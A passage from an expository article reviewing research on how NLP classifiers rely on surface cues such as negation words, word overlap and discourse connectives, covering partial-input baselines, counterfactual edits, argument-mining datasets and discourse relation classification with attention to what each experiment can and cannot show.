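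Later work supports the basic finding. Rodrigues and colleagues reran six systems from the 2018 competition on the mirrored data. The systems scored between 46.6% and 55.5%, and the winner fell from 71.4% to 50.0%. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, joined each reason, warrant and claim into a sentence and had nine pretrained models choose the more probable one. The models were not fine-tuned on ARCT, so they had no chance to learn the dataset's cues. All nine scored slightly higher on the mirrored version than on the original, with the best, RoBERTa-large, scoring 59.9% and 54.3% respectively. The high scores on the original test set evidently came from fine-tuning on the original training set.

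The models date from 2018 and 2019 and are far weaker than current ones, so their scores don't indicate how today's systems would handle such arguments.

### Why a partial-input score can mislead

In a partial-input test, researchers train a second model on data with part of each input removed, and evaluate that model instead of the one in question. The hypothesis-only classifiers for SNLI and MNLI therefore do not show whether a model that also receives the premise uses it.

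In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) directly tested whether a trained model relies on cues. They fine-tuned two copies of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on SNLI. The copy given only hypotheses scored 70%, compared with 91% for the copy given both sentences. They then collected test examples that a hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, since cues were most likely to have influenced predictions there, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed.

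One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl was walking the ox in a green field, so the pair was a contradiction. In the new premise, she sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, so the pair is an entailment. The hypothesis is unchanged, so a model that uses only the hypothesis will still predict "contradiction".

RoBERTa labelled about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs correctly. A bag-of-words model that also saw both sentences labelled 16% correctly. Srikanth and Rudinger got a similar result, about 75%, on another 300 examples from a related task, in which the model decides whether a new sentence strengthens or weakens a hypothesis. They call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", meaning that a good score is only a reason to suspect the full model.

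RoBERTa scored well below its average when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment, getting only 21 of 50 right (42%). Neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to contain an added detail, and the model may have still treated that detail as a sign of neutrality even after the new premise confirmed it. Its 73% average across all six kinds of edit is also well below its 91% on ordinary test pairs, though hand-edited premises may be harder for other reasons. The model seems to use the premise most of the time but sometimes relies on the cues.

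A *poor* partial-input score is no proof of innocence either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, give a neat demonstration. They add one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and let the combination determine the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
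| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with each label, so it doesn't help a model that sees only one sentence of a pair. But a model that sees both sentences can predict the label from the code words alone.

A milder version of this happens in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis got 70.1% of the test set right. When Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the premise, it got 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the examples it had missed. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", adding the word "camera" changed the answer from entailment to contradiction, which was correct. A person would see no contradiction between "camera" and a crying boy, but the model probably did because children in the training captions smile at cameras.

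Connectives are natural candidates for such combinations because they relate one span of text to another. A "but" in the hypothesis might not help predict the label by itself, yet help considerably when combined with the end of the premise. A hypothesis-only test would miss this.

### Showing the model a single word

Gardner and colleagues avoid the problem of the second model by testing the trained model directly. To estimate how strongly it associates "nobody" with contradiction without any context, they give it two artificial inputs, one with "nobody" as the premise and an empty hypothesis, and one with the reverse. They then average the probabilities it assigns to "contradiction".

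They did this for two groups of words per label. Every word that occurs at least 20 times in the dataset went to the label with which it has its highest *z*, the measure of how clearly a word's association with the label exceeds chance. They then took the 50 words with the highest *z* for that label and the 50 with the lowest. If the model had ignored single-word associations, it would give both groups about the same probability. The differences were:

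| Model and dataset | Label | High-*z* minus low-*z* words |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, trained on SNLI | entailment | +14.7 points |
| ALBERT, trained on SNLI | neutral | +7.9 points |
| ALBERT, trained on SNLI | contradiction | +12.5 points |
| RoBERTa, trained on RTE | entailment | +2.2 points |

Many of the high-*z* words are ordinary, such as "for" and "near", and their confidence is only a little above the prior. The model learned these slight tendencies as well as the strong ones. Gardner and colleagues suggest that the effect is smaller for RTE because RTE has roughly a hundredth of SNLI's data. The two rows are also for different models, so dataset size may not be the whole explanation.

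They acknowledge that real premises are longer than one word, and that a model may react differently to "nobody" in an empty example than to the same word in a sentence. A 12-point shift could decide the label of a doubtful example and have no effect on a clear one. The comparison may also reflect word frequency. Since *z* grows with the number of occurrences, the high-*z* group contains more common words, and the model may simply make more confident predictions for words it has seen often. The probe is good evidence that the model learned the associations, but it doesn't measure how much they affect its answers to real examples.

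### Editing the cue out of real examples

A counterfactual edit removes a cue from an input without changing its meaning, to test whether a model relies on the cue. For example, if a model's probability for "contradiction" falls from 92% to 84% when someone rewrites the hypothesis without "never" but with the same meaning, the change in wording must account for the eight-point drop. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate this method in *UNMASK*. Their system looks for cues in a dataset, checks which ones a trained model relies on, and then tries to reduce that reliance. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, each trained on MNLI with three random seeds.

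GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It must write each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. The negation pattern, for instance, returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 words, including "never", "not" and "don't". A program can run these expressions to count each pattern exactly, with no further judgement by a language model. From 5,000 MNLI pairs, GPT-4o produced 625 candidates, and removing duplicates and faulty expressions left 172.

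To test whether a pattern is associated with a label, the system counts the examples with and without the pattern that have that label or another one. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a two-by-two table at least this lopsided if pattern and label were unrelated. Unlike the *z*-test, it suits small counts. The system runs the test on 70% of the sample with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and repeats the test on the remaining 30%. It then ranks the patterns that pass by odds ratio, confidence and the share of the label's examples that have the pattern, which Ravuru and Srivastava call coverage. The top ten go on to the next stage.

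The system next tests the model on training examples that contain the pattern but don't have its usual label. A model that relies on negation should answer "contradiction" more often for these pairs than for pairs without negation. All ten patterns passed this screening for both models. This evidence is only suggestive, because entailed and neutral hypotheses that contain "never" may resemble contradictions in other ways.

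GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The Python expression checks that the pattern is gone. A different language model, Qwen3-32B, then labels the new pair without being given the intended label. If the labels disagree, the system rejects the edit and GPT-4o tries again with feedback.

**Measuring the shift.** For each accepted edit *x′* of an example *x*, and the label *y* that goes with the pattern, the system computes

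Δp = P(*y* | *x′*) − P(*y* | *x*)

A pattern counts as verified if the average Δp is below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value under 1%. The paired test uses each example as its own control, which removes differences in difficulty between examples.

Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. For each model, the same patterns passed with all three seeds. The shifts below are evidently BERT's, because RoBERTa's shifts were under 3 points for the three patterns that passed only for BERT.

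| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Mean Δp (points) | Verified on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Over half the words of the shorter sentence in common | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | both |
| Over 40% of all words in common | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
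| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | both |
| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| Absolutes in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
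| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

The ranking of cues by odds ratio has little relation to their ranking by shift. BERT's largest shifts are for word overlap, whose odds ratios are modest. Some of the cues with the strongest associations, such as opposite absolutes, produced almost no shift in RoBERTa. Both models were trained on the same data, so counts from that data could not have predicted this difference between them.

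### The pattern with an odds ratio of 10

Ravuru and Srivastava emphasize the last row, where neither model passed the test for the pattern with the strongest association. They take this as a sign that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model exploits the pattern. That is true in general, but this row is weak evidence for it.

BERT's probability for "contradiction" fell by 7.4 points when the edits removed the pattern, more than it did for two patterns that passed. This pattern did not pass because it had only 27 pairs, which gave a p-value of 0.113 on the t-test. By the paper's calculation, a test of that size would detect such an effect only about a third of the time. A rough 95% interval runs from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 2. BERT may well rely on this pattern, but the result is "not verified".

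The odds ratio is uncertain too. It comes from the 30% of the sample kept for replication, about 1,500 pairs. According to the appendix, the pattern has a confidence of 0.83 there and occurs in 1.0% of contradictions. These figures and the odds ratio are consistent with the pattern occurring in six pairs, five of them contradictions. The pattern had already passed in the other 70% of the sample, so it isn't a fluke of six examples, but the Wilson interval for five out of six runs from 44% to 97%. Although its odds ratio is 10, the pattern covers fewer than one MNLI pair in 200.

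### What the edits change

Only one of the ten patterns involves connectives, and it does not show that BERT relies on them. It requires "and", "but" or "however" in the premise and "never" or "always" in the hypothesis, so an edit can remove the pattern by changing "never" without changing "but". The Python expression also compares whole space-separated strings in lower case, so it misses "However," at the start of a sentence, where writers most often put it.

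Most edits remove several patterns at once, because GPT-4o tries to eliminate every pattern present in an example. The shift Δp measures their joint effect, so Ravuru and Srivastava describe it as an upper bound on what a single pattern contributes.

An example in their appendix shows a bias in the opposite direction. The original hypothesis, about temples in Nepal, uses "neither" and "nor" to deny that Hindu or Buddhist ones can be pagodas, because "no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The edit counts as removing four patterns, including negation in the hypothesis, even though "cannot" is a negation, because the list of 21 words contains "can't" but not "cannot". If BERT treats "cannot" like the listed words, its probability will barely change, and the test will understate how much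 it relies on negation.

Some edits may not preserve the label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found that 45 did. The other five were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely". An accurate model should assign a lower probability to contradiction after a change like that. If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the model detected the change every time, its average probability for contradiction would fall by nearly ten points even if it did not rely on a cue.

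BERT and RoBERTa received the same edited pairs, and for three patterns BERT's probability fell by 7 to 10 points while RoBERTa's hardly changed. RoBERTa is the more accurate model on MNLI, so it should have reacted at least as strongly if those edits had changed the meaning. BERT's shifts on these patterns therefore probably reflect reliance on the wording. For the six patterns that both models share, the edits alone can't show whether the models rely on the wording or respond to small changes in meaning, although earlier work found the overlap and negation cues by other means.

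### The null result on sentiment

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on sentiment analysis, using BERT, one random seed and two film-review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. The patterns were lists of evaluative words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful" for positive reviews or "worst", "cheap" and "lazy" for negative ones. The associations were strong, with average odds ratios of about 5 and average confidences above 80%. There were enough examples to test five of the ten SST-2 patterns and eight of the ten IMDB ones. None of them passed, and the average shift was −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 on IMDB.

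They had expected this because they think sentiment words express what the task measures, whereas word overlap has no logical connection to entailment. In the appendix, they also describe the words as correlations that the models "have learned to ignore". This is a quite different explanation and hard to believe, since it would be strange for a sentiment classifier to ignore "excellent" and "terrible". In a separate experiment, erasing the directions in BERT's internal representation that correspond to the eight IMDB patterns cut its accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%.

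A simpler explanation is the design of the test. Each edit has to remove the listed word and keep the review's sentiment, so the natural edit to "the acting is terrible" is "the acting is dreadful". The new word is as negative as the old one, so a model that only counts negative words will give the same answer as before, and so will a model that understands the review perfectly. A shift near zero is therefore consistent with either model.

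GPT-4o's instructions forbid replacing a word with a synonym that isn't on the list, but the checks described in the paper test only whether the pattern is gone and the label is unchanged. "Dreadful" passes both. The human audit might have caught such swaps, but it covered inference and toxicity, not sentiment. The "cannot" in the temple example shows that they can get through.

Two other factors push the shift towards zero. IMDB reviews average 231 words and usually contain several evaluations, so removing one leaves plenty of evidence for the same label. And when a classifier is already 99% sure of its answer, the probability may barely change even if the underlying score moves a good deal. Measuring the shift in log-odds would help with this second problem.

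Removing words close to a label's meaning doesn't always give a null result. On a third task, CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, the largest shift for any pattern. An insult expresses toxicity about as directly as "awful" expresses a bad opinion. The results may differ because a comment can remain toxic without the insult, through a threat or a slur that the model recognises less well, while a short negative film review has to include criticism of the film somewhere.

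The sentiment result therefore shows only that, with one model and one seed, removing particular evaluative words while keeping the evaluation made no detectable difference. It leaves open how BERT would treat "unfortunately" or "sadly", which are in none of the twenty word lists. Those words would allow a cleaner experiment, since "Unfortunately, the hinge broke" stays negative when an editor deletes the first word, while "The acting is terrible" needs a replacement for "terrible" to stay negative.

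## What happens when the marker is missing

Writers often leave connectives out, so a classifier trained on text full of "but" and "because" will encounter text without them. If its accuracy then falls, it may have learned to rely almost entirely on the marker. Alternatively, the marker may have carried part of the meaning, and the text no longer supports the same label without it. Many experiments measure only accuracy, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

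### A dataset labelled by five phrases

Argument mining is the task of finding arguments in text. In its simplest form, a model decides whether a single sentence is an argument. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) asked whether models trained for this on one dataset can do it on another. They reviewed 52 datasets and kept 17, covering sources including student essays, presidential debates, medical abstracts, Wikipedia and tweets. They drew 850 sentences per label from each dataset.

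They then trained four related models on each dataset: BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), and WRAP, which had extra training on tweets that was meant to teach it what arguments have in common. They scored the models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Random guessing gets about 0.5 here.

One of the 17 datasets is UC Santa Cruz's *Argument Extraction Corpus* (AEC), which contains sentences from online debates about evolution, gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Feger and colleagues say its labels are based on five phrases: "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that". The university describes the annotations as judgements of argument quality, so the phrases may have served to select sentences rather than define arguments. But the scores suggest the labels used in the experiment follow the phrases closely.

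| Experiment with AEC | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on AEC, best model | 0.96 |
| The same after removal of function words, markers and punctuation, four models | 0.51 to 0.59 |
| Trained on AEC, tested on another dataset | 0.63 at most, sometimes below 0.5 |
| Trained on the 16 other datasets, tested on AEC, four models | 0.51 to 0.57 |

The 0.96 is the highest in-dataset score of all 17, and it falls by far the most after removal. A cue cannot add more to accuracy than the share of examples it appears in, so the rare markers in the DiscSense table could add almost nothing. In AEC, the five phrases together evidently cover most of the sentences labelled as arguments, so they can account for nearly the whole score.

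If a sentence counts as an argument because it contains "so" or "if", then deleting those words removes the basis for the label, and a human reader could not recover the label either. The fall to between 0.51 and 0.59 therefore does not show that the models process text poorly.

The transfer results are more informative because the other datasets contain complete sentences. A model trained on AEC did not need to learn what makes a sentence an argument apart from the marker phrases, and it did poorly on datasets whose annotators had used a different criterion, such as whether the sentence makes a claim. In that sense AEC offers a shortcut, but the model learned its training labels faithfully, and the problem is what those labels stand for.

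### Datasets where topic words are enough

Feger and colleagues ran the same program on all 17 datasets. It deleted all discourse markers, all punctuation, and common words such as "the", "against" and "because", which removed about half the words in each sentence. One essay sentence, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily", became "increase routes people transport easily".

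On most of the other datasets, this had little effect. The best score fell from 0.79 to 0.78 on UKP, a collection of sentences on eight controversial topics, and from 0.89 to 0.87 on ABSTRCT, a set of medical abstracts. On FINARG, which contains company earnings calls, it rose from 0.68 to 0.69. The largest fall outside AEC was on TACO, a set of tweets, where the best score dropped from 0.88 to 0.77. Averaged over the 16 datasets other than AEC, the best score fell by about 0.05.

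The remaining content words, such as "government" or "abortion", must therefore carry most of the information. Feger and colleagues conclude that the models tend to rely on shortcuts tied to such words. Sentences labelled as arguments use largely different content words from other sentences, so a model can do well by learning which subjects go with which label. This is a different failure from the one on AEC. Unlike a model that relies on markers, a model that relies on topics performs almost as well after the markers are deleted.

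The transfer experiments support the same conclusion. The average score was 0.79 when the researchers trained and tested on the same dataset. When they tested on a different dataset, 97% of the scores were below that average and 62% were below 0.65. Deleting the function words and markers had little effect on the average transfer score, which went from 0.58 to 0.56 for BERT and from 0.56 to 0.55 for DistilBERT, and stayed at 0.57 for RoBERTa. WRAP had the highest average, 0.61, and the largest drop, to 0.56. Only WRAP's drop was statistically significant, which suggests that its extra training had taught it to use some of the deleted words.

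These results can be read in several ways, partly because Feger and colleagues do not make clear in their main text whether they retrained the models on the stripped sentences. If they did, the experiment resembles the hypothesis-only tests for natural language inference. It would show how well a model can do with the content words alone, but not whether a model that sees the whole sentence uses "because". The deletion also removes much more than markers. In a second essay example, it removes "should" and the question mark, which turns a question about road spending into something like a statement. The drop on TACO could come from any of the deleted words.

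Shortcuts are not the only cause of low transfer scores. The datasets define arguments differently, so a sentence labeled as an argument in one might not count as one in another. Feger and colleagues found some good transfer between similar sources. For example, BERT trained on SCIARK, a set of scientific papers about sustainable development, scored 0.82 on ABSTRCT.

### How much a connective says about a relation

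In discourse relation classification, the marker is an even stronger cue than in most argument datasets. In *Using Syntax to Disambiguate Explicit Discourse Connectives in Text*, Pitler and Nenkova (2009) used the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), which has 18,459 instances of 100 connectives. The four broad relations to choose from were Expansion, Comparison, Contingency (such as cause) and Temporal. A naive Bayes classifier given only the connective chose correctly 93.67% of the time. Two human annotators agree on the broad relation about 94% of the time, so there was almost no room for improvement. Adding information about the grammar around the connective raised accuracy only to 94.15%.

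The few errors mostly involve connectives with more than one meaning. "Since" can introduce a time or a reason, and over half of the mistakes involved the Temporal class. The score also covers only words already identified as discourse connectives. Identifying them is a separate problem. "Or", for example, is a discourse connective in only 2.8% of its occurrences.

A classifier that looks only at connectives has no evidence to use when they are missing, which is common. In a hand-annotated corpus of newspaper articles, Marcu and Echihabi (*An Unsupervised Approach to Recognizing Discourse Relations*, 2002) found cue phrases in only 61 of 238 contrasts between neighbouring clauses and 79 of 307 explanations. Researchers therefore need classifiers that recognise relations without connectives, but labelling such examples by hand is slow and expensive.

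### Labelling by connective, then deleting it

Marcu and Echihabi proposed using connectives to label examples automatically. Their program searched a billion words of English for simple patterns. Wherever a sentence began with "But", the program labelled that sentence and the one before it as a contrast. It labelled the two halves of a sentence joined by "because" as an explanation, and those joined by "if" as a condition. This produced about 3.9 million contrasts, 890,000 explanations, 1.2 million conditions and 1.8 million elaborations, in which one span adds detail to the other. For comparison, the program also collected pairs of sentences that were unlikely to be related.

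The labels are sometimes wrong. In the hand-annotated corpus, 89 of 106 sentences that opened with "But" contrasted with the sentence before. Marcu and Echihabi hoped that such simple patterns would still produce training data with few errors.

The program then deleted the connective from every example. Otherwise the classifier would have learned that "if" and "then" signal a condition, which is just the rule that had produced the labels. With the connective gone, it had to use the remaining words. Marcu and Echihabi used a naive Bayes model of word pairs, one word from each span. For spans *W*₁ and *W*₂, it chooses the relation *r* with the highest value of

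log P(*r*) + Σ log P((*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ) | *r*)

where the sum runs over every pair of a word *w*ᵢ from *W*₁ and a word *w*ⱼ from *W*₂. If "good" in one span often goes with "fails" in the other when the relation is contrast, that pair raises the score for contrast.

Classifiers that chose between two relations were up to 93% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that chose among six classes, including the two kinds of unrelated pairs, was 49.7% accurate, compared with 16.7% for guessing. But the test examples came from the same patterns as the training examples, so each had originally contained a connective.

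Marcu and Echihabi also tested two-way classifiers on hand-annotated relations, this time leaving the connectives in the training data. Their contrast-versus-elaboration classifier recognised 60 of the 61 contrasts with a cue phrase and 123 of the 177 without one. But it also labelled many elaborations as contrasts, so it was right on only 64% of the combined examples. Labelling every example an elaboration would have been right on 88%.

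### Poor results on naturally unmarked text

Sporleder and Lascarides (2008), in *Using automatically labelled examples to classify rhetorical relations*, tested classifiers trained on pairs that had been labelled automatically from their connectives, which were then deleted. The classifiers generalised poorly to the pairs the method was meant for, those written without an unambiguous connective.

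The figures come from Sporleder's follow-up, *Manually vs. Automatically Labelled Data in Discourse Relation Classification*. The task was to choose among five relations, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. BoosTexter, a system that combines many simple decision rules, had access to 41 linguistic features of each pair, while the naive Bayes model used word pairs.

| Training examples | Test examples | BoosTexter | Naive Bayes |
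|---|---|---|---|
| Connective deleted | Connective deleted | 61% | 42% |
| Connective deleted (about 72,000) | Naturally unmarked | about 26% | about 26% |
| Naturally unmarked, labelled by hand (about 500) | Naturally unmarked | 40% | |

Fewer than 140 hand-labelled examples were as useful for BoosTexter as 72,000 automatically labelled ones. Faulty labels can't explain this, since only 2% of a sample of the 72,000 contained an error. The type of classifier can't explain it either, since the performance of two very different classifiers fell to the same level.

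One cause was that, in the automatic data, the relation Continuation nearly always linked two separate sentences, presumably because phrases such as "secondly" tend to open a sentence. Deleting the connective did not remove this pattern, so BoosTexter learned to predict Continuation only for pairs of separate sentences. The rule failed on naturally unmarked text, where Continuation occurred more often within a single sentence.

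Sporleder tried to improve the training data by keeping only the automatically labelled examples that most resembled unmarked ones. She picked 525 of the most similar examples using a classifier that could tell the two kinds apart 75% of the time. Adding them to 525 hand-labelled examples lowered accuracy from about 40% to 35%, while adding 525 random ones lowered it to 38%. Selecting a subset of the 41 features made little difference. With only automatically labelled training data, the selected features gave 25.6% accuracy on average and the full set gave 25.4%.

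Sporleder and Lascarides suggested two reasons for the failure. Marked and unmarked examples may differ too much in their language, as with Continuation, or deleting an unambiguous marker may change what the example means.

### When deletion changes the relation

*Exploiting Linguistic Cues to Classify Rhetorical Relations* (Sporleder and Lascarides, 2005) reports a small pilot study of whether people can recognise a relation after its connective is removed. Three trained annotators labelled 50 short passages, most of which had lost a connective, and were right about 71% of the time. In one example, a woman "doesn't make bookings but she fills notebooks" with recommendations, and the negation and parallel clauses still suggest a contrast when "but" is deleted. The annotators identified 90% of the result relations and 83% of the contrasts, but only 57% of the summaries.

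Liu, Wan and Strube (2024), in *What Causes the Failure of Explicit to Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition?*, made this the centre of their explanation. They call a change in the relation after deletion "label shift":

Rel(*Arg1*, *Conn*, *Arg2*) ≠ Rel(*Arg1*, *Arg2*)

Here *Arg1* and *Arg2* are the two spans and *Conn* is the connective. Elsewhere in machine learning, label shift usually means a change in how common each label is, which is a different problem.

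In one example, a bank's stock plummets, and "then" its management recommends suspending the dividend. The PDTB label is Asynchronous, meaning that one event follows the other. Without "then", the dividend decision reads as the reason for the fall, so the relation becomes Cause and the order of events is reversed. If the training data keep the original label, a classifier learns to predict Asynchronous for text that readers would take as Cause.

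Other deletions leave the relation unclear. If a sentence says that managers sold a business "after" Japanese competitors took over the market, a reader who sees it without the connective could fill in either "after" or "because". In other cases no relation is evident, sometimes because the spans are too short.

To estimate how common this is, Liu and colleagues took 100 random examples from the PDTB, deleted the connectives and had two trained students label what was left. The relation differed from the original in 37 examples (the 95% interval is about 28% to 47%). Some of these differences are probably ordinary disagreement, because the students did not always agree with each other (their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73). Having them label the same examples with the connectives in place would show how many.

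They then looked for the effect in the whole corpus. For each half of the PDTB, explicit and implicit, they trained RoBERTa on the spans without connectives and compared its predictions with and without a connective in the input. For the implicit examples, they used the connective that the PDTB annotators had written down as fitting each pair. Adding the connective changed the prediction for about 30% of the explicit examples and about 5% of the implicit ones.

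This contrast shows that adding a word to the input does not by itself disrupt the classifier's predictions. The low figure for implicit examples is unsurprising, though, because the annotators chose connectives that matched the relation they had already inferred from the text. The 30% figure describes RoBERTa's answers, which may change when a person's would not, so the 37 human judgements are better evidence that the meaning itself changed.

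Grammar seems to have the most influence on how much an example shifts when its connective is removed. Liu and colleagues measured this shift by comparing RoBERTa's internal representations of each example with and without the connective, where lower similarity meant a larger shift. The strongest predictor of low similarity was whether the connective was a conjunction, such as "because", or an adverb, such as "then". Whether the connective had several meanings was a much weaker predictor. Deleting a conjunction breaks the sentence's structure, which can change the representation without changing the relation, so this measure may also pick up some examples whose meaning stayed the same.

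### Separating a model's error from a change in the text

The 37 examples show why the score after deletion can mislead. Suppose a classifier labels all 100 examples correctly with their connectives, but gives only 63 the original label after deletion. If readers changed their labels for the same 37 examples in the same way, the classifier's new labels are correct, even though they lower its score and make it seem to have relied on connectives.

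Now suppose the classifier keeps the original label for only 40 examples, all of them among the 63 whose relation readers still recognised. In the other 23 of those 63, the remaining words support the original relation, but the classifier misses it. Only these 23 show that it relied on the connective and ignored the rest of the meaning.

Deleting a marker is a valid counterfactual edit only if the correct label stays the same, and checking this requires relabeling the text after deletion. In AEC, the correct label probably changes if it depends on the deleted phrases. In Marcu and Echihabi's training examples, the original label is still correct after deletion in some cases but not in others, and the classifier learns from both.

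### Two remedies and what they recover

Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the damage in two ways. One was to discard training examples whose similarity was below the average for their relation, because the connective seemed to matter most in those examples.

The other approach was to restore the missing connective. The model receives the two spans with a gap between them, learns to predict the connective that belongs there, and classifies the relation from the spans and its prediction. This resembles DiscSense, where a model also predicts a marker that is not in the text, but here the classifier uses the predicted marker as input.

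The table gives F1 scores (in percent) on naturally implicit relations for the four broad relations in two versions of the PDTB. The GUM column covers a corpus with a different set of relations.

| Training | PDTB 2.0 | PDTB 3.0 | GUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit examples, connectives deleted | 41.5 | 45.3 | 32.5 |
| With filtering only | 44.4 | 44.5 | 34.8 |
| With connective prediction only | 45.4 | 46.0 | 34.2 |
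| With both | 51.3 | 51.0 | 37.6 |
| Implicit examples (upper bound) | 59.7 | 67.2 | 56.8 |

Each remedy helps little on its own, and filtering alone slightly lowers the score on PDTB 3.0, partly because it shrinks the training set. Training on the filtered examples gave higher scores than training on a random sample of the same size, 44.4 against 39.1 on PDTB 2.0 and 44.5 against 40.1 on PDTB 3.0.

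Together, the remedies close a little over half of the gap to the upper bound on PDTB 2.0, about a quarter on PDTB 3.0 and about a fifth on GUM. Label shift therefore explains part of the gap. Liu and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from differences in sentence structure and in how common each relation is. Some label shift probably remains after filtering, so the recovered share does not measure how much harm label shift did.

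A more laborious approach is to relabel the text after deleting the connectives. *Fine-Grained Evaluation for Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2025) took explicit examples from the PDTB and from transcripts of TED talks, kept those whose connectives writers can freely omit, such as "for instance" and "in other words", and deleted the connectives. Two annotators then spent more than a month labelling the 7,102 pairs by hand. When these were added to the PDTB's implicit examples, RoBERTa's macro F1 over 16 fine-grained relations rose from 53.1% to 62.0%.

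Much of that gain came from relations that had been very rare. Disjunction went from 30 examples to 251, and RoBERTa's F1 on it rose from 0 to 48%. The researchers also seem to have run cross-validation on the combined data. If so, some test examples were former explicit pairs, and the improvement may be smaller on natural implicit text.

When the connectives are removed, a model can still use other surface cues instead of working out the relation from meaning. The same study found that when the relation is Purpose, the second span contains an infinitive such as "to sign autographs" in 98.7% of the examples that models labelled correctly and 46.5% of those they got wrong. This suggests that models use the infinitive as a cue, though examples with infinitives may be easier for other reasons.

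### "But" in a Japanese dialogue parser

With newer language models, too, only some markers matter. Tomisaki, Mikami and colleagues (2026), in *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs*, studied dialogues in which one Minecraft player tells another what to build. They had GPT-5.1 translate an English corpus of these dialogues into Japanese, then fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3, an open-weight language model, to label the relation between each new clause and earlier ones. Each model receives the new clause, up to 15 clauses before it, and the relations already identified among those earlier clauses.

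The researchers picked five connectives and three sentence-final particles that might signal particular relations, deleted each from the test dialogues, and ran the parser again. The table covers the five connectives and one particle, for the parser based on the standard Llama 3. Its third column shows each marker's confidence, which is the fraction of clauses with the marker that are in the relation.

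| Marker | Relation | Clauses with the marker in this relation | Predictions that survived deletion | F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *demo* ("but") | Contrast | 46 of 54 | 2 of 46 | 0.73, 0.11 |
| *dakara* ("so") | Elaboration | 41 of 47 | 41 of 42 | 0.77, 0.77 |
| *sositara* ("then") | Narration | 36 of 40 | 33 of 35 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| *jaa* ("well, then") | Result | 316 of 379 | 300 of 308 | 0.91, 0.91 |
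| *sorekara* ("and then") | Narration | 36 of 54 | 31 of 46 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| *ne* (seeks agreement) | Acknowledgement | 145 of 369 | 142 of 145 | 0.86, 0.85 |

*Demo* and *dakara* indicate their relations about equally well, with confidences of 85% and 87%. Yet the parser dropped nearly all of its Contrast predictions without *demo* but kept nearly all of its Elaboration predictions without *dakara*. The other parser, which had further training on Japanese text, behaved the same way. Its F1 for Contrast fell from 0.77 to 0.14, and it kept only 2 of 48 predictions.

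Deleting *sorekara* changed 15 of 46 Narration predictions, but F1 alone would not show this because the test set contains almost 700 Narrations. Deleting *demo* can affect the score for Contrast much more, since the word accompanies 46 of only 68 Contrasts. F1 rose slightly without *sorekara*, which may have happened because the parser had predicted Narration too often for clauses with that word.

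Most of the markers matter little because the parser can also use the relations among earlier clauses. In these dialogues, one instruction tends to follow another, so the earlier relations help to predict the next. When Tomisaki and colleagues withheld them, the parser's F1 for Narration fell from 0.89 to 0.04, and the weighted average over all relations fell from 0.81 to 0.47. Contrast fell only from 0.73 to 0.66, presumably because *demo* was still in the text.

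The collapse without *demo* could still reflect a change in the relation between the clauses. In one English pair from the corpus, a player announces bad news and adds, "but it's an easy fix". Without "but", the addition could be read as a comment on the news, which is another relation in the scheme. Tomisaki and colleagues scored the shortened clauses against the original labels, so some of the examples counted as missed Contrasts may no longer have expressed a contrast.

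A further experiment suggests that this is not the whole explanation. The researchers replaced the words of all the earlier clauses with a placeholder, leaving only the relations among them and the new clause. A contrast holds between two clauses, so a parser that compared their meanings should have done much worse. The F1 for Contrast fell only from 0.77 to 0.73 in the Japanese parser with extra Japanese training, and it stayed at 0.77 in the English parser. It fell from 0.73 to 0.59 in the Japanese parser based on standard Llama 3, which may have relied more on the earlier words. The parser with extra Japanese training could identify most contrasts without the earlier words, but almost none without *demo*.

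## What happens when the marker is present but the label differs

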